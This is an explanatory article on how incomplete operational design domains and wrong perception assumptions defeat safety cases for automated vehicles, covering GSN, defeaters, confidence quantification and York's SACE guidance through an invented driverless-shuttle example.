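# How incomplete operating-environment definitions and wrong perception assumptions defeat safety arguments

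## Safety cases, operating conditions and defeaters

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and medical devices, and regulators now ask makers of driverless vehicles for them. Many authors call a safety case an "assurance case" or "safety assurance case". Strictly, a safety case is one kind of assurance case, because an assurance case can concern any property of a system, such as security.

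A safety case applies only to the stated use and stated environment. A vehicle may be safe enough on dry city streets but dangerous on ice, so an argument that covers only dry streets does not show that the vehicle is safe on ice. A safety case can therefore fail even when every part of the vehicle works as designed, if the case omits an operating condition, describes one so loosely that two readers interpret it differently, or states one incorrectly.

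*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the modern safety case to the 1970s, when safety cases first had to include an argument explaining how the design, checks and tests together made the system safe. In the 1990s, engineers structured this argument as a tree of claims with evidence at the bottom.

### Who writes a safety case and who reviews it

The system's developer writes the safety case, and people outside the development team review it. This arrangement is new for road vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) described the drafts a month earlier. They would require manufacturers to show, in a documented safety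 case of claims, arguments and supporting evidence, that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A type approval authority reviews the case under the UN Regulation, and a designated assessor reviews it under the parallel Global Technical Regulation.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the drafters chose not to set a single performance figure for a vehicle to pass. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. California took a similar approach in April 2026. Automotive Fleet reports that manufacturers there must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a light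 vehicle, or 500,000 with a heavy one, first with a safety driver and then again without one. They must also prepare a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operations.

All this places a lot of trust in a safety case written by people who want it to succeed. Bloomfield and Rushby consider confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information to fit existing beliefs, a natural concern because the team is building a case for its own system. They write that competent outside reviewers are a good defence, but that these reviewers usually examine the case only periodically, and mostly towards the end.

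### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing the argument as a diagram. It originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, and a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British company with a community purpose, now maintains it. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six principal elements:

- A **goal** is a claim, that is, a statement that is either true or false and needs support.
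- A **strategy** describes the reasoning that connects a goal to the smaller goals beneath it.
- A **solution** is a reference to an item of evidence, such as a test report.
- **Context** gives the conditions and definitions under which to read a goal or a strategy.
- An **assumption** is "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement": the authors rely on it and offer no evidence for it inside the case.
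- A **justification** gives the reason for including or wording a goal or strategy as the authors did, and leaves the meaning of the claim unchanged.

Arrows with solid heads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to context, assumptions and justifications. In the standard's example, the top goal is that an industrial press "is acceptably safe to operate within CCC Whatford Plant". Three context elements point to documents describing the press, its operation and the plant. If the owners moved the press to another factory, they would need to review the argument, even if the press itself had not changed.

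Context in a GSN diagram applies to the whole argument below the point where it is attached, so it need not be repeated at each step. Anything missing from the context near the top is therefore also missing from the argument below it, down to the evidence. SCSC stresses that GSN only documents an argument that somebody asserts, so the diagram does not make the argument any truer.

Opinions differ on whether an assumption needs evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby want every reasoning step to be deductive in the end, meaning that the smaller claims guarantee the larger one. If the guarantee depends on a further condition, they write it down as a "side claim", which some people call an assumption, and require evidence for it. They accept a side claim without evidence in an early draft, as a reminder that something is missing. In GSN, an assumption may remain without evidence in the final version.

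### The operational design domain and perception

The central piece of context for an automated vehicle is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its makers designed the driving system to operate in. Several standards word the definition slightly differently. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), a white paper from a consortium of vehicle makers, suppliers and engineering firms, uses a definition that covers "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and the traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

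The top claim in MISRA's argument is that the responsible parties have taken all appropriate measures to prevent harm to people "in the intended environments", which a context element identifies as public roads as specified in the ODD. The claim does not cover use outside the ODD's limits. Regulators can also change those limits. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced rules that allow the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to restrict where, how fast and in what weather a manufacturer's vehicles may drive.

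Other organisations control some of the conditions. A vehicle maker may assume that the city repairs its street lamps and repaints its crossings. MISRA observes that each organisation makes such assumptions about the others' work, that no single organisation is responsible for ensuring they hold, and that nobody knows to what extent anyone checks them in practice. It recommends that each organisation at least write down the significant assumptions.

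Perception turns sensor data into a description of objects, road and free space. The usual sensors are cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A detector is the software that picks out objects such as pedestrians from the sensor data. Its developers cannot calculate its error rate from the design, so they measure it on a collection of scenes, and the result applies only to similar scenes. An assumption about perception is therefore nearly always an assumption about the ODD as well.

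### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning. Suppose a commuter expects a bus at 8:10 because the timetable at the stop lists one, but today is a public holiday and the timetable is for working days. The holiday is a defeater because, although the timetable is genuine and the commuter has read it correctly, it no longer gives any reason to expect the bus.

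Engineers often write defeaters as clauses that begin with "unless". In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) give the example of a claim that a small drone has enough battery charge to complete its flight, with the defeater "Unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated." Theorists distinguish rebutting defeaters, which attack the claim, from undermining defeaters, which attack the validity of the evidence, and undercutting defeaters, which attack the step from evidence to claim.

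The bus is an example of a context defeater, a doubt that a condition or assumption behind the argument is missing, vague or false. Gohar and colleagues' "contextual defeaters" overlap with this category. They include unexpectedly strong wind that drains the drone's battery, but also broken hardware and pilots' miscalculations, where the stated conditions may be sound.

Bloomfield and Rushby compare defeaters to hazards and say reviewers should search an argument for ways it could be wrong, just as engineers search a design for ways it could hurt someone. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests building a counter-case, an argument meant to refute the claim under review. When reviewers find a defeater, the team can refute it, change the system or the argument to remove it, or explicitly accept it as a residual risk.

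Sources differ on how to treat a claim while a defeater against it remains unresolved. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats the claim as unsupported, along with every claim above it up to the top. SCSC leaves the extent of the damage to expert judgement, since a goal with several independent supports may still hold after losing one. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the assumptions, including operating conditions, that the team used to judge how plausible a defeater was, so that reviewers know to reopen the question if those conditions change.

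### A driverless shuttle

The following example is invented. A company wants to run a small driverless shuttle with a camera and a lidar through the streets of a city. Its safety case has many parts, and the part about pedestrians looks like this:

| Label | Element | Content |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal (top claim) | The risk of hitting a pedestrian is acceptably low within the ODD. |
| C1 | Context (the ODD) | Urban streets, up to 40 km/h, day and night, dry or light rain. |
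| S1 | Strategy | Argue separately about detecting pedestrians and about stopping for them. |
| J1 | Justification | A shuttle that detects a pedestrian in time and then stops does not hit that person. |
| G2 | Goal | The shuttle detects pedestrians in time to stop. |
| G3 | Goal | The shuttle stops for the pedestrians it detects. |
| A1 | Assumption | The detector misses at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrian encounters within stopping distance. |
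| A2 | Assumption | Camera and lidar errors are independent. |
| Sn1 | Solution | Track tests. |
| Sn2 | Solution | Recorded drives. |

An encounter begins when a pedestrian in the shuttle's path comes within its stopping distance. At 40 km/h, with half a second for processing and steady braking at 4 metres per second squared, this distance is about 21 metres. The encounter counts as a miss if the detector fails to report the pedestrian at that point.

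The track tests support G3. Engineers pull a dummy pedestrian across a closed course and check that, once the shuttle detects the dummy, it stops before reaching it. The recorded drives support G2. Staff mark every pedestrian in the recordings by hand and compare their marks with what each sensor found. Suppose the camera missed 1 pedestrian in 100, the lidar also missed 1 in 100, and the shuttle brakes if either of them detects someone. If A2 is true, the chance that both miss the same person is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000, which is the figure in A1.

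To check A1 by counting misses, the company would need about 30,000 encounters, even if the detector never missed anyone. A detector that misses exactly 1 in 10,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through that many without a miss, so a record with no misses would give 95 per cent confidence that the true miss rate is below 1 in 10,000. The encounters would also have to be a fair sample of those the shuttle will meet in service. The company has far fewer, so it enters A1 as an assumption. GSN permits this, but Bloomfield and Rushby would ask for the evidence.

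Suppose the shuttle drives into a low sun just after a shower, and glare from the wet road hides a pedestrian from the camera. C1 contains nothing about the height of the sun or water left on the road, so readers cannot tell whether G1 covers that journey. If the recorded drives include no such journeys, they do not support A1 in those conditions.

Or suppose A2 is false, because a person in dark, wet clothing at night is hard for the camera to detect and also returns little laser light to the lidar. If the lidar missed half the people the camera missed, the two together would miss 1 person in 200 instead of 1 in 10,000, even though each sensor's own miss rate was unchanged.

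### Kinds of evidence

Argument theory can show which claims in a safety case lose their support when a condition turns out to be false, which helps in assessing how much the failure matters. How often this happens in real safety cases can't be determined from the theory.

A reader can find gaps in a published safety case by comparing its stated ODD and perception assumptions with what its argument needs. But a gap may cause no harm on the road, and the company may have addressed it in an unpublished document.

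Controlled perception tests examine the assumptions more directly. An experimenter changes one thing, such as the rain, the light or the pedestrian's clothes, holds the rest fixed and counts the missed detections. Such a test can prove an assumption false for a particular detector, but it does not show how often the condition would occur on the shuttle's streets. Crash and recall investigations tie a condition to actual harm, or to a defect serious enough for a recall. Because investigators start from the failures, however, they learn little about the journeys on which the same condition did no damage.

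Monitoring vehicles in service can supply the missing frequencies, since it covers the roads, weather and people that the vehicles actually encounter. However, the vehicle does much of the recording itself, so if its detector misses a pedestrian, there may be no record of the miss unless another sensor or a person notices.

Experiments on reviewing test whether people or language models can find such faults in a written safety case before anyone rides in the shuttle. To score the answers, the experimenters need a list of the faults actually present, and nobody has a complete list for a real safety case.

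## How a false or missing condition defeats an argument

### Rebutting, undercutting and undermining

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeaters for defeasible reasons, which support a conclusion only until some further fact turns up. Most later writers have adopted his distinction. If P is a defeasible reason for believing Q, a rebutting defeater is a reason for denying Q. An undercutting defeater attacks the connection between P and Q and leaves open whether Q is true. In Pollock's example of undercutting, an object looks red, which is normally a reason to think it is red. The object may still be red, but learning that a red lamp is shining on it removes that reason, because a white object would look red there too.

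The lamp is a context defeater. Anyone who judged the object to be red assumed the lighting was ordinary, probably without noticing, and the argument "it looks red, so it is red" has no premise about lighting.

In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013) applied this kind of analysis to assurance cases. They named their method eliminative argumentation, and it follows Francis Bacon's idea that people support a claim by eliminating the reasons for doubting it. They illustrate the three kinds of defeater with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, that rebuts the conclusion. If Tweety is a bat, that undermines the premise. If Tweety is a juvenile of a flying bird species, the premise is true but the conclusion is uncertain, which undercuts the step between them.

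"Undermining" here covers only attacks on evidence or premises, such as a complaint that the test logs are inaccurate. Authors define the other labels differently. Bloomfield and Rushby use "undercutting" for evidence too weak to justify the required confidence, while *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes an undercutting defeater simply as a reason for doubting the claim. When comparing two safety cases, checking what each defeater attacks is safer than relying on its label.

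A reviewer can write the same fault in the context as a rebutting, undercutting or undermining defeater. Suppose again that a low sun on a wet road hides a pedestrian from the shuttle's camera. The reviewer could rebut G2 with "Unless the shuttle fails to detect pedestrians in glare from a wet road," or undercut the step from the recorded drives to G2 with "Unless the drives included no low sun on wet roads." If staff marked the pedestrians by looking at the camera images, the reviewer could also undermine the recordings themselves with "But staff could not mark people whom the glare also hid from them." The wording affects what the company does next. It would answer the rebutting defeater with a test in glare, the undercutting one with a log of sun heights and road conditions, and the undermining one with another way of marking pedestrians, perhaps from the lidar.

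Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence by counting how many reasons for doubt have been eliminated. They write 4|6 for their main example, in which engineers have eliminated four of six reasons to doubt that the key markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. They read this as "four out of six" and insist that it is not a fraction. The two remaining doubts, "Unless the population of users was atypical" and "Unless usage conditions were atypical", both concern context.

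Under this count, overlooking a condition can raise confidence, because full confidence means only that engineers have eliminated every doubt they identified. A shuttle team that never considered glare could reach 6|6, while a more careful team that considered it but had not yet tested it would have 6|7. The paper accepts that someone can always raise another doubt and that engineers must at some point decide they have resolved enough. It puts less weight on the total than on the list of remaining doubts, which is more useful to a reviewer anyway.

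### Four faults on the shuttle's route

The three labels only identify which part of the argument a reviewer objects to. Following the shuttle through four different situations helps show what has gone wrong with the operating conditions.

In the first, a cloudburst catches the shuttle between two stops. C1 allows nothing heavier than light rain, so the shuttle has left its ODD. G1 covers only driving within the ODD, so it remains true even if the shuttle hits someone in the downpour, but it no longer applies to this journey. More testing in light rain would not change that. The company's safety case is missing a further claim it needs, that the shuttle recognises heavy rain and comes to a safe stop. Recognising heavy rain is a perception task and would need its own evidence.

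On another evening the shuttle drives in light rain after dark, which C1 clearly allows. The company recorded drives on dry nights and on rainy afternoons, but never on a rainy night. Its recordings are genuine, its counts are correct, and the detector may work well on rainy nights. The argument fails because it generalizes from the recorded drives to all the driving that the ODD permits. The effect of an unsampled condition on the failure rate depends on how common the condition is and how much worse the detector performs in it.

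Suppose the rain stopped ten minutes ago and the road is still wet. C1 reads "dry or light rain". The test engineer takes "dry" to mean that no rain is falling, and the operator takes it to mean that the road is dry. G1 therefore has no single meaning, and the two have agreed to different claims. On the engineer's reading, the shuttle may set off, and the question is whether the recorded drives included wet roads. On the operator's reading, the shuttle is outside its ODD and should stay at the stop. The company has to decide which reading it meant, because no test can settle that.

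Finally, a pedestrian in dark, wet clothing crosses at night. The ODD clearly covers the journey, but A2, the assumption that camera and lidar errors are independent, is false. The company's arithmetic was correct, but multiplying 1/100 by 1/100 required that independence. G2 therefore loses the support that A1 and A2 gave it. More drives of the same kind would help only if staff compared the two sensors' misses for each pedestrian.

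A single crash can involve several of these faults. If the pedestrian in dark clothing had crossed on a rainy night, the company would have had both an untested condition and a false assumption, and fixing one would have left the other in place.

### Whether a reviewer can challenge context

C1 is a list of driving conditions, and a list is neither true nor false. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who reviewed methods for putting numbers on safety arguments, criticised one method for treating context nodes as conditions that could hold to a greater or lesser degree. They objected that in GSN "context is not a proposition", a remark that Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) quote in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. A GSN assumption can be true or false. A2, for example, is a complete sentence that a reviewer can deny.

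However, by attaching the list in C1 to G1, the company implies that the list describes where and when the shuttle will run, that its terms are clear, and that it omits nothing that matters to pedestrians. Any of these claims could be false, although none of them appears in the diagram.

A reviewer can record such an objection using GSN's dialectic extension, a later addition for recording challenges. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains that a challenge in this extension is a special arrow that can point at a node or at another arrow. A reviewer could therefore challenge the arrow that joins C1 to G1, rather than C1 itself, with the words "This list omits water left on the road." A large X marks any goal or arrow that a challenge refutes, and according to the GSN standard, engineers will then usually redraw that part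 of the argument.

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing safety cases, makes the implied propositions explicit. If the company rewrote G2 in this style, it might divide the claim into four subclaims about detecting pedestrians on dry days, dry nights, rainy days and rainy nights. These establish G2 only if they cover every case, so the company must add and separately justify a side claim (SC1): "No other condition in the ODD needs separate treatment." Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a side claim could logically be written as an ordinary premise, but they keep it separate because side claims are often the main source of the remaining doubt.

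The company could instead define the vague term "dry" in a concretion step, which Assurance 2.0 uses to replace a loose expression with a precise one. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who has installed a light. The argument that the light is OK rests on the bulb, the switch and the wiring, with a side claim that nothing else matters. A reviewer objects that all three could be OK now and fail next week. They attach this objection to the side claim, but say that in a fuller case it would probably challenge a missing concretion step, because somebody had read "OK" as "OK now" without saying so. The disagreement over wet roads similarly involves an unstated reading of "dry".

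In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby points to hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, as a way to justify a claim that nothing is missing. Engineers can present evidence about the method they used, how diligently they applied it, which standards they followed and how well the method has worked in the past. In his account, this replaces a possible gap with evidence that there is no gap, which assessors can weigh. For SC1, the company might cite weather records for the route, a published checklist of driving conditions and some months of observation.

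Stating SC1 is an improvement on attaching C1 without comment, because somebody has to defend the list as complete. But the evidence for SC1 describes a search, and a diligent search can still miss low sun on wet roads, in which case SC1 would be false despite being well supported. A GSN argument can include the same completeness claim as an ordinary goal, but an Assurance 2.0 argument has a visible logical gap without it.

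### One defeater from doubt to resolution

Bloomfield and colleagues designed rules for their software tool, Clarissa/ASCE, to work out how a defeater affects the rest of a case. Every claim counts as true, false or unsupported. An assumption counts as true if it is marked as an assumption and justified. A claim with nothing beneath it counts as unsupported. A claim that rests on others counts as true if all its subclaims and its side claim are true. Otherwise, it normally counts as unsupported.

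Suppose that SC1, its four subclaims, G1, G2 and G3 all count as true. A reviewer then attaches a defeater, D1, to SC1: "The four conditions leave out low sun on wet roads." D1 has no evidence under it yet, so it is only a doubt, but it still makes SC1 unsupported, whatever evidence the company has put beneath that claim. G2 now has a side claim that no longer counts as true, so G2 becomes unsupported, and so does G1. G3, the claim about stopping, still counts as true because it does not depend on SC1. The case is now "open", and the company cannot treat it as complete.

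The top claim becomes unsupported rather than false, for two reasons. First, D1 may damage SC1 only partly, or may be irrelevant. Second, the argument has the form "if these subclaims and this side claim are true, then G2 is true", so inferring that G2 is false because the side claim is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. The shuttle might detect every pedestrian in the glare, although nobody has shown that it does. The authors make an exception for an exact defeater, which states the precise negation of the claim it attacks, so that claim is false if the defeater is true. When they published these rules, their tool did not yet support reasoning with false claims.

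The company now has to investigate D1, and the investigation can end in several ways.

The company might refute the defeater, D1. Its engineers search the recordings from dry days and find a thousand encounters on wet roads under a low sun, with no more misses than elsewhere. They use this evidence in an argument beneath D1 to show that its claim is false. Under the rules, D1 then no longer affects the case, and SC1, G2 and G1 become true again. The company can keep D1 and its refutation as commentary for the next reviewer who has the same worry.

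New drives may instead confirm the defeater by showing that the camera does miss people in the glare. The company must then make a repair. It can improve the camera and add a fifth subclaim with its own evidence, install a monitor that detects the dangerous condition while the shuttle is running (a remedy that Bloomfield and colleagues mention), or exclude low sun on wet roads from the ODD. The exclusion is easy to write down, but as with the cloudburst, the shuttle must now recognise the condition and stop. After the repair, the company marks D1 as addressed, and the tool treats it as a comment.

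The remaining option is to accept D1 as a residual risk, which the company has to justify by the likelihood and severity of the harm. Bloomfield and Rushby add that a significant risk can never be residual, and that minor risks can add up, so ten might be acceptable where a hundred would not. If the justification passes, the rules assign D1 the value false, as they would if engineers had refuted it. G1 becomes true again, even though the shuttle still misses people in the glare. The status of the top claim doesn't show whether the doubt was refuted or accepted, so readers have to check the defeater itself. The judgement of likelihood is also weak here, because a company that left a condition out of its ODD has probably never measured how often it occurs.

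These rules spread doubt upwards, from a challenged claim to the claims that depend on it. Bloomfield and colleagues admit in a footnote that "there can be no uncontested rule for propagation of doubt". If a reviewer challenges a step just below the top claim, the whole argument may be establishing the wrong claim, which would cast doubt on everything underneath as well. In the dispute over "dry", for example, if staff sorted the recordings into dry and rainy drives before anyone had defined the word, they may need to sort and count them again, yet the upward rules leave the claims about those recordings marked as true. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that no calculation can decide which parts of an argument need correcting. They use propagation to check whether the argument is complete and to direct attention to likely problems.

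### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Under these rules an idle doubt and a devastating one have the same effect until somebody investigates. Other researchers want a finer scale. One candidate is Subjective Logic, a form of probabilistic logic in which an assessor's "opinion" about a claim consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. A fourth number, the base rate a, is the probability the assessor would give the claim without any evidence, and is often 0.5. With r observations in favour of the claim and s against it,

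b = r / (r + s + W)

d = s / (r + s + W)

u = W / (r + s + W)

W is a fixed weight, usually 2, that controls how quickly uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate. The expected probability that the claim is true is b + a × u.

In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) apply the formulas to a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. The detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of only 0.0008. They then increase the uncertainty by hand because they may not know enough about the quality of the dataset.

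Only that manual adjustment can account for a missing condition, because the formulas use only counts. 2,440 cones filmed at noon would produce the same tiny uncertainty as 2,440 cones filmed in every kind of light. The belief of 0.9558 is essentially the detector's success rate on the test set. After such a result, a company should have almost no confidence in a claim that the success rate is at least 99 per cent.

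Assessors can also derive belief, disbelief and uncertainty from defeaters. *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases*, a help page for modelling software from the German research institute fortiss, shows an example whose top goal is labelled 15/29 because engineers have ruled out 15 of its 29 defeaters. The software converts such counts into the three values. This goes further than Goodenough and colleagues, who did not regard their count as a fraction. A defeater that nobody has listed still has no effect on the result.

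Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, extend the calculation to a whole GSN diagram, including its assumptions. If assumption A belongs to goal G, they read the goal as "G, given A". An assessor can carry this conditional claim up to the top of the argument, or combine it with an opinion about A to obtain an opinion about G alone. When there is no uncertainty, the second calculation is the ordinary rule

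P(G) = P(A) × P(G given A) + P(not A) × P(G given not A).

Suppose the shuttle company is 80 per cent sure that the sensor errors are independent (A2). It is 95 per cent sure of G2 if the errors are independent and 20 per cent sure if they are not. Its confidence in G2 is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 80 per cent. The calculation works because someone wrote A2 down as a statement. It leaves out any condition the company never thought of, and it makes no sense to be 80 per cent sure of a list such as C1.

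Graded and three-valued assessment can give very different results for an unfinished argument. In the worked example, one goal has no evidence and so has an uncertainty of 1. It is one of two redundant supports for the same parent, and the top claim still reaches a belief of 0.86 when all the available evidence is perfect. Under the general rule of Assurance 2.0, a single unsupported subclaim would leave the top claim unsupported. The graded result seems fairer when the missing evidence is a second, redundant line, but it would be a bad result if the unfinished goal were the only one about driving at night.

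*Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) showed how to include defeaters in these calculations, which requires a further operation. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues name two operators that came out of this work, the refuting challenger and the skeptical challenger. For the cone detector, they use the refuting challenger, which moves belief into disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged. They apply it when the detector violates a safety threshold in operation, because they consider a violation specific counter-evidence and not just a reason for uncertainty. The skeptical challenger's name suggests that it is milder and turns the lost belief into uncertainty.

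When an omitted condition reduces belief in a claim, the lost belief can be counted as disbelief or as uncertainty, and the choice affects the claim's expected probability. Suppose the company's opinion about G2 is 0.90 belief, 0.04 disbelief and 0.06 uncertainty, and the company halves its belief after a reviewer points out that glare was omitted. If the lost half becomes disbelief, the new opinion is 0.45, 0.49 and 0.06, and with a base rate of 0.5 the expected probability of G2 is 48 per cent. If it becomes uncertainty, the opinion is 0.45, 0.04 and 0.51, and the expected probability at the same base rate is about 71 per cent.

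Until someone tests the detector in glare, uncertainty is a more accurate description than disbelief, because the company has no evidence that the detector fails there. However, about 26 points of the 71 per cent come only from the base rate, which counts half of the uncertainty in the shuttle's favour. A cautious assessor could set the base rate to zero, and both calculations would then give 45 per cent. Separate values for uncertainty and disbelief would still be useful for deciding what to do, since high uncertainty calls for tests and high disbelief calls for a repair.

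The other faults on the shuttle's route need different handling. Once someone shows that the camera and the lidar miss the same people, disbelief in A2 should rise. The cloudburst should leave the opinion about G1 unchanged, because that opinion concerns driving within the ODD. The company should not assign numbers to G1 until it has decided what "dry" means.

Even specialists can confuse disbelief with uncertainty. In one comparison, Herd and colleagues vary their opinion about an assumption and find that confidence in the top claim falls as confidence in the assumption falls. They label the lowest setting "full uncertainty", but they enter 0 for belief, 1 for disbelief and 0 for uncertainty, which in their notation means that the assumption is certainly false.

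Some researchers doubt that assessors can supply such exact figures. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, lists subjectivity, precision and the failure to account for defeaters among the weaknesses of existing quantitative methods. His alternative is a language called Certus, in which assessors use phrases such as "very high belief". *Certus* (2025) represents these phrases by fuzzy sets, which allow partial membership in a category, and treats a defeater as a negative premise that assessors can also find more or less credible. Before calculating, the software checks that the formulas follow 12 rules for the effect of defeaters.

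### Yes-or-no soundness and the objections to numbers

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) first ask for a yes-or-no judgement of whether an argument is sound, meaning that its steps are logically valid and its premises deserve belief. They want soundness to be "indefeasible", which means that its writers have considered and answered objections so thoroughly that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Developers and assessors may stop once the argument meets this standard. Meeting it does not bring certainty, because more sensors may fail than anyone expected and people may misjudge evidence, but those doubts should be recorded as residual risks.

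This standard is appealing because good evidence for one condition cannot make up for missing evidence for another. If the step from the recordings to G2 needs recordings from both dry days and rainy nights, it fails when there are none from rainy nights, even if there are thousands of clean ones from dry days.

This standard is severe, and some philosophers think it misdescribes ordinary argument. Rushby calls his approach "natural language deductivism", a name the philosopher Trudy Govier coined as a criticism, because in her view informal arguments do not work like proofs. He answers that the premises need only be reasonable or plausible for the conclusion to be so too. Learned detectors pose a particular problem. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that justifying a machine-learning system after the fact may be infeasible, because it lacks the structure and design that could provide reasons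 to believe in its properties. The shuttle's detector is such a system, so the company relies heavily on its sample of drives.

Graydon and Holloway made the best-known attack on numerical confidence. They examined 12 published methods of calculating confidence and altered the inventors' own examples until the results became implausible. Bloomfield and Rushby describe these counterexamples in detail and defend their own method against them.

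In one counterexample, 19 of a parent claim's 20 subclaims deserve high confidence and one deserves very little. Most methods still give the parent claim a high value. A simple average of 19 subclaims at 95 per cent and one at 5 per cent is about 90 per cent. If the weak subclaim concerned detection at night, a reader who saw only that average would miss the most important fact in the case. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that in Assurance 2.0 nobody calculates confidence until the argument has been judged sound, and that assessors would never have accepted the weak subclaim as true.

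Graydon and Holloway also show that the result can depend on how the author divides a claim. Two subclaims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent. If the author splits the stronger one into ten parts at 95 per cent each, the average rises to 90.9 per cent, although the evidence hasn't changed. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this contrived, since each tenth of a test campaign should earn less confidence than the whole campaign. Their reply is fair if the assessors remember to lower the figures, but a company that split "dry days" into ten kinds of dry day would have an incentive not to lower them.

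The counterexample most relevant to missing conditions uses Zhao and colleagues' argument that a system is safe because engineers have identified and eliminated hazards A and B, provided that the list of hazards is complete. Graydon and Holloway varied only the confidence that the list is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby then recalculated the example by multiplying that confidence by the 90 per cent confidence in the subclaims.

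| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence in safety, Zhao and colleagues' method | Confidence in safety, by multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.460% | 76.5% |
| 0.01% | 86.404% | 0.009% |

The middle column gives an absurd result, because an assessor who is almost certain that engineers have overlooked a hazard remains 86 per cent confident that the system is safe. Multiplication gives sensible answers here, and it supports the practice of writing completeness as a side claim that can lower confidence in every claim above it.

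Besides multiplying by a side claim, the assessor has to choose a formula for combining the subclaims that suits the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with three subclaims at 90, 85 and 80 per cent. The parent claim receives 55 per cent under the most cautious formula and 99.7 per cent under the most generous, which assumes that the doubts about the subclaims are independent and that any one subclaim is enough to dispel the concern. For the shuttle's two sensors, the generous formula would make the same assumption as A2, so a false belief about the sensors could also produce false confidence in the safety case.

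Graydon and Holloway complain more broadly that numbers convey a false sense of precision. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this happens, and cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious doubts about seals in cold weather. But words can also mislead, as when officials understood "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. As a compromise, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence only for arguments that have already been judged sound, and use the results to compare arguments or decide where to put more effort. They consider Subjective Logic unsuitable for this because its users try to judge both the soundness and the strength of an argument with one set of numbers.

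This order of work deals well with doubts that somebody has raised. It helps less if nobody at the company has thought of low sun on wet roads. The assessors would then honestly judge SC1 to be true and, if asked for a number, would give a high one. The argument would pass the yes-or-no test, and the later multiplication by 99 per cent would hardly lower the confidence in G2.

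## Published safety cases: gaps in the definition of the operating environment

To defend its list of driving conditions as complete, a company has to explain how it drew up the list. Universities and standards bodies publish guidance on this, and regulators have begun to ask manufacturers for a declared ODD. The guidance helps a team remember conditions it would otherwise forget, but it doesn't provide a way to prove that a list for an ordinary street is complete. Some of the people who wrote it think a complete list is impossible.

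### York's procedure for defining the operating context

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), describes an eight-stage process for building the safety case of an autonomous system. The University of York team first issued the guidance in July 2022 and revised it in July 2026, mainly changing the stage on verification. Stage 1 covers the operating context in four activities.

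The developers first write down what the system does by itself and what it leaves to people. In one of York's examples, a robot that carries small packages around an office relies on a person to load them safely. The shuttle company would have to state whether an attendant rides along and what they must watch for.

They then describe the environment in an operational domain model, York's general name for what the car industry calls the ODD. It should state the assumptions about when, where and under what conditions the system will work. The model needs enough detail to show differences that matter to safety, but not so much that there are too many combinations to analyse. For example, a robot's model that lists doors should also give their material, because lidar may fail to detect a translucent door. A model for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area should list children and adults separately,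 but C1, the ODD of the invented shuttle, does not mention people at all.

The third activity concerns operating scenarios. A scene is a snapshot of the surroundings and everyone in them, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes. For example, a robot in an office corridor is a scene, and the robot and a member of staff approaching the same corner from opposite directions is a scenario. Experienced people with different backgrounds review the scenarios and may use simulations to do so. The developers can also check the scenarios against data from systems already in operation, to see whether those systems met anything the scenarios leave out. A company whose shuttles have never carried passengers would have to borrow such data or collect it with a safety driver on board.

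Finally, the developers turn their results into an argument. Its top claim is that the operating context "completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation". In one branch, they argue that the domain model includes every element of the environment that could affect safety, each in enough detail. In another, they argue that they have identified the relevant scenarios "completely and correctly". The evidence is the model and two validation reports.

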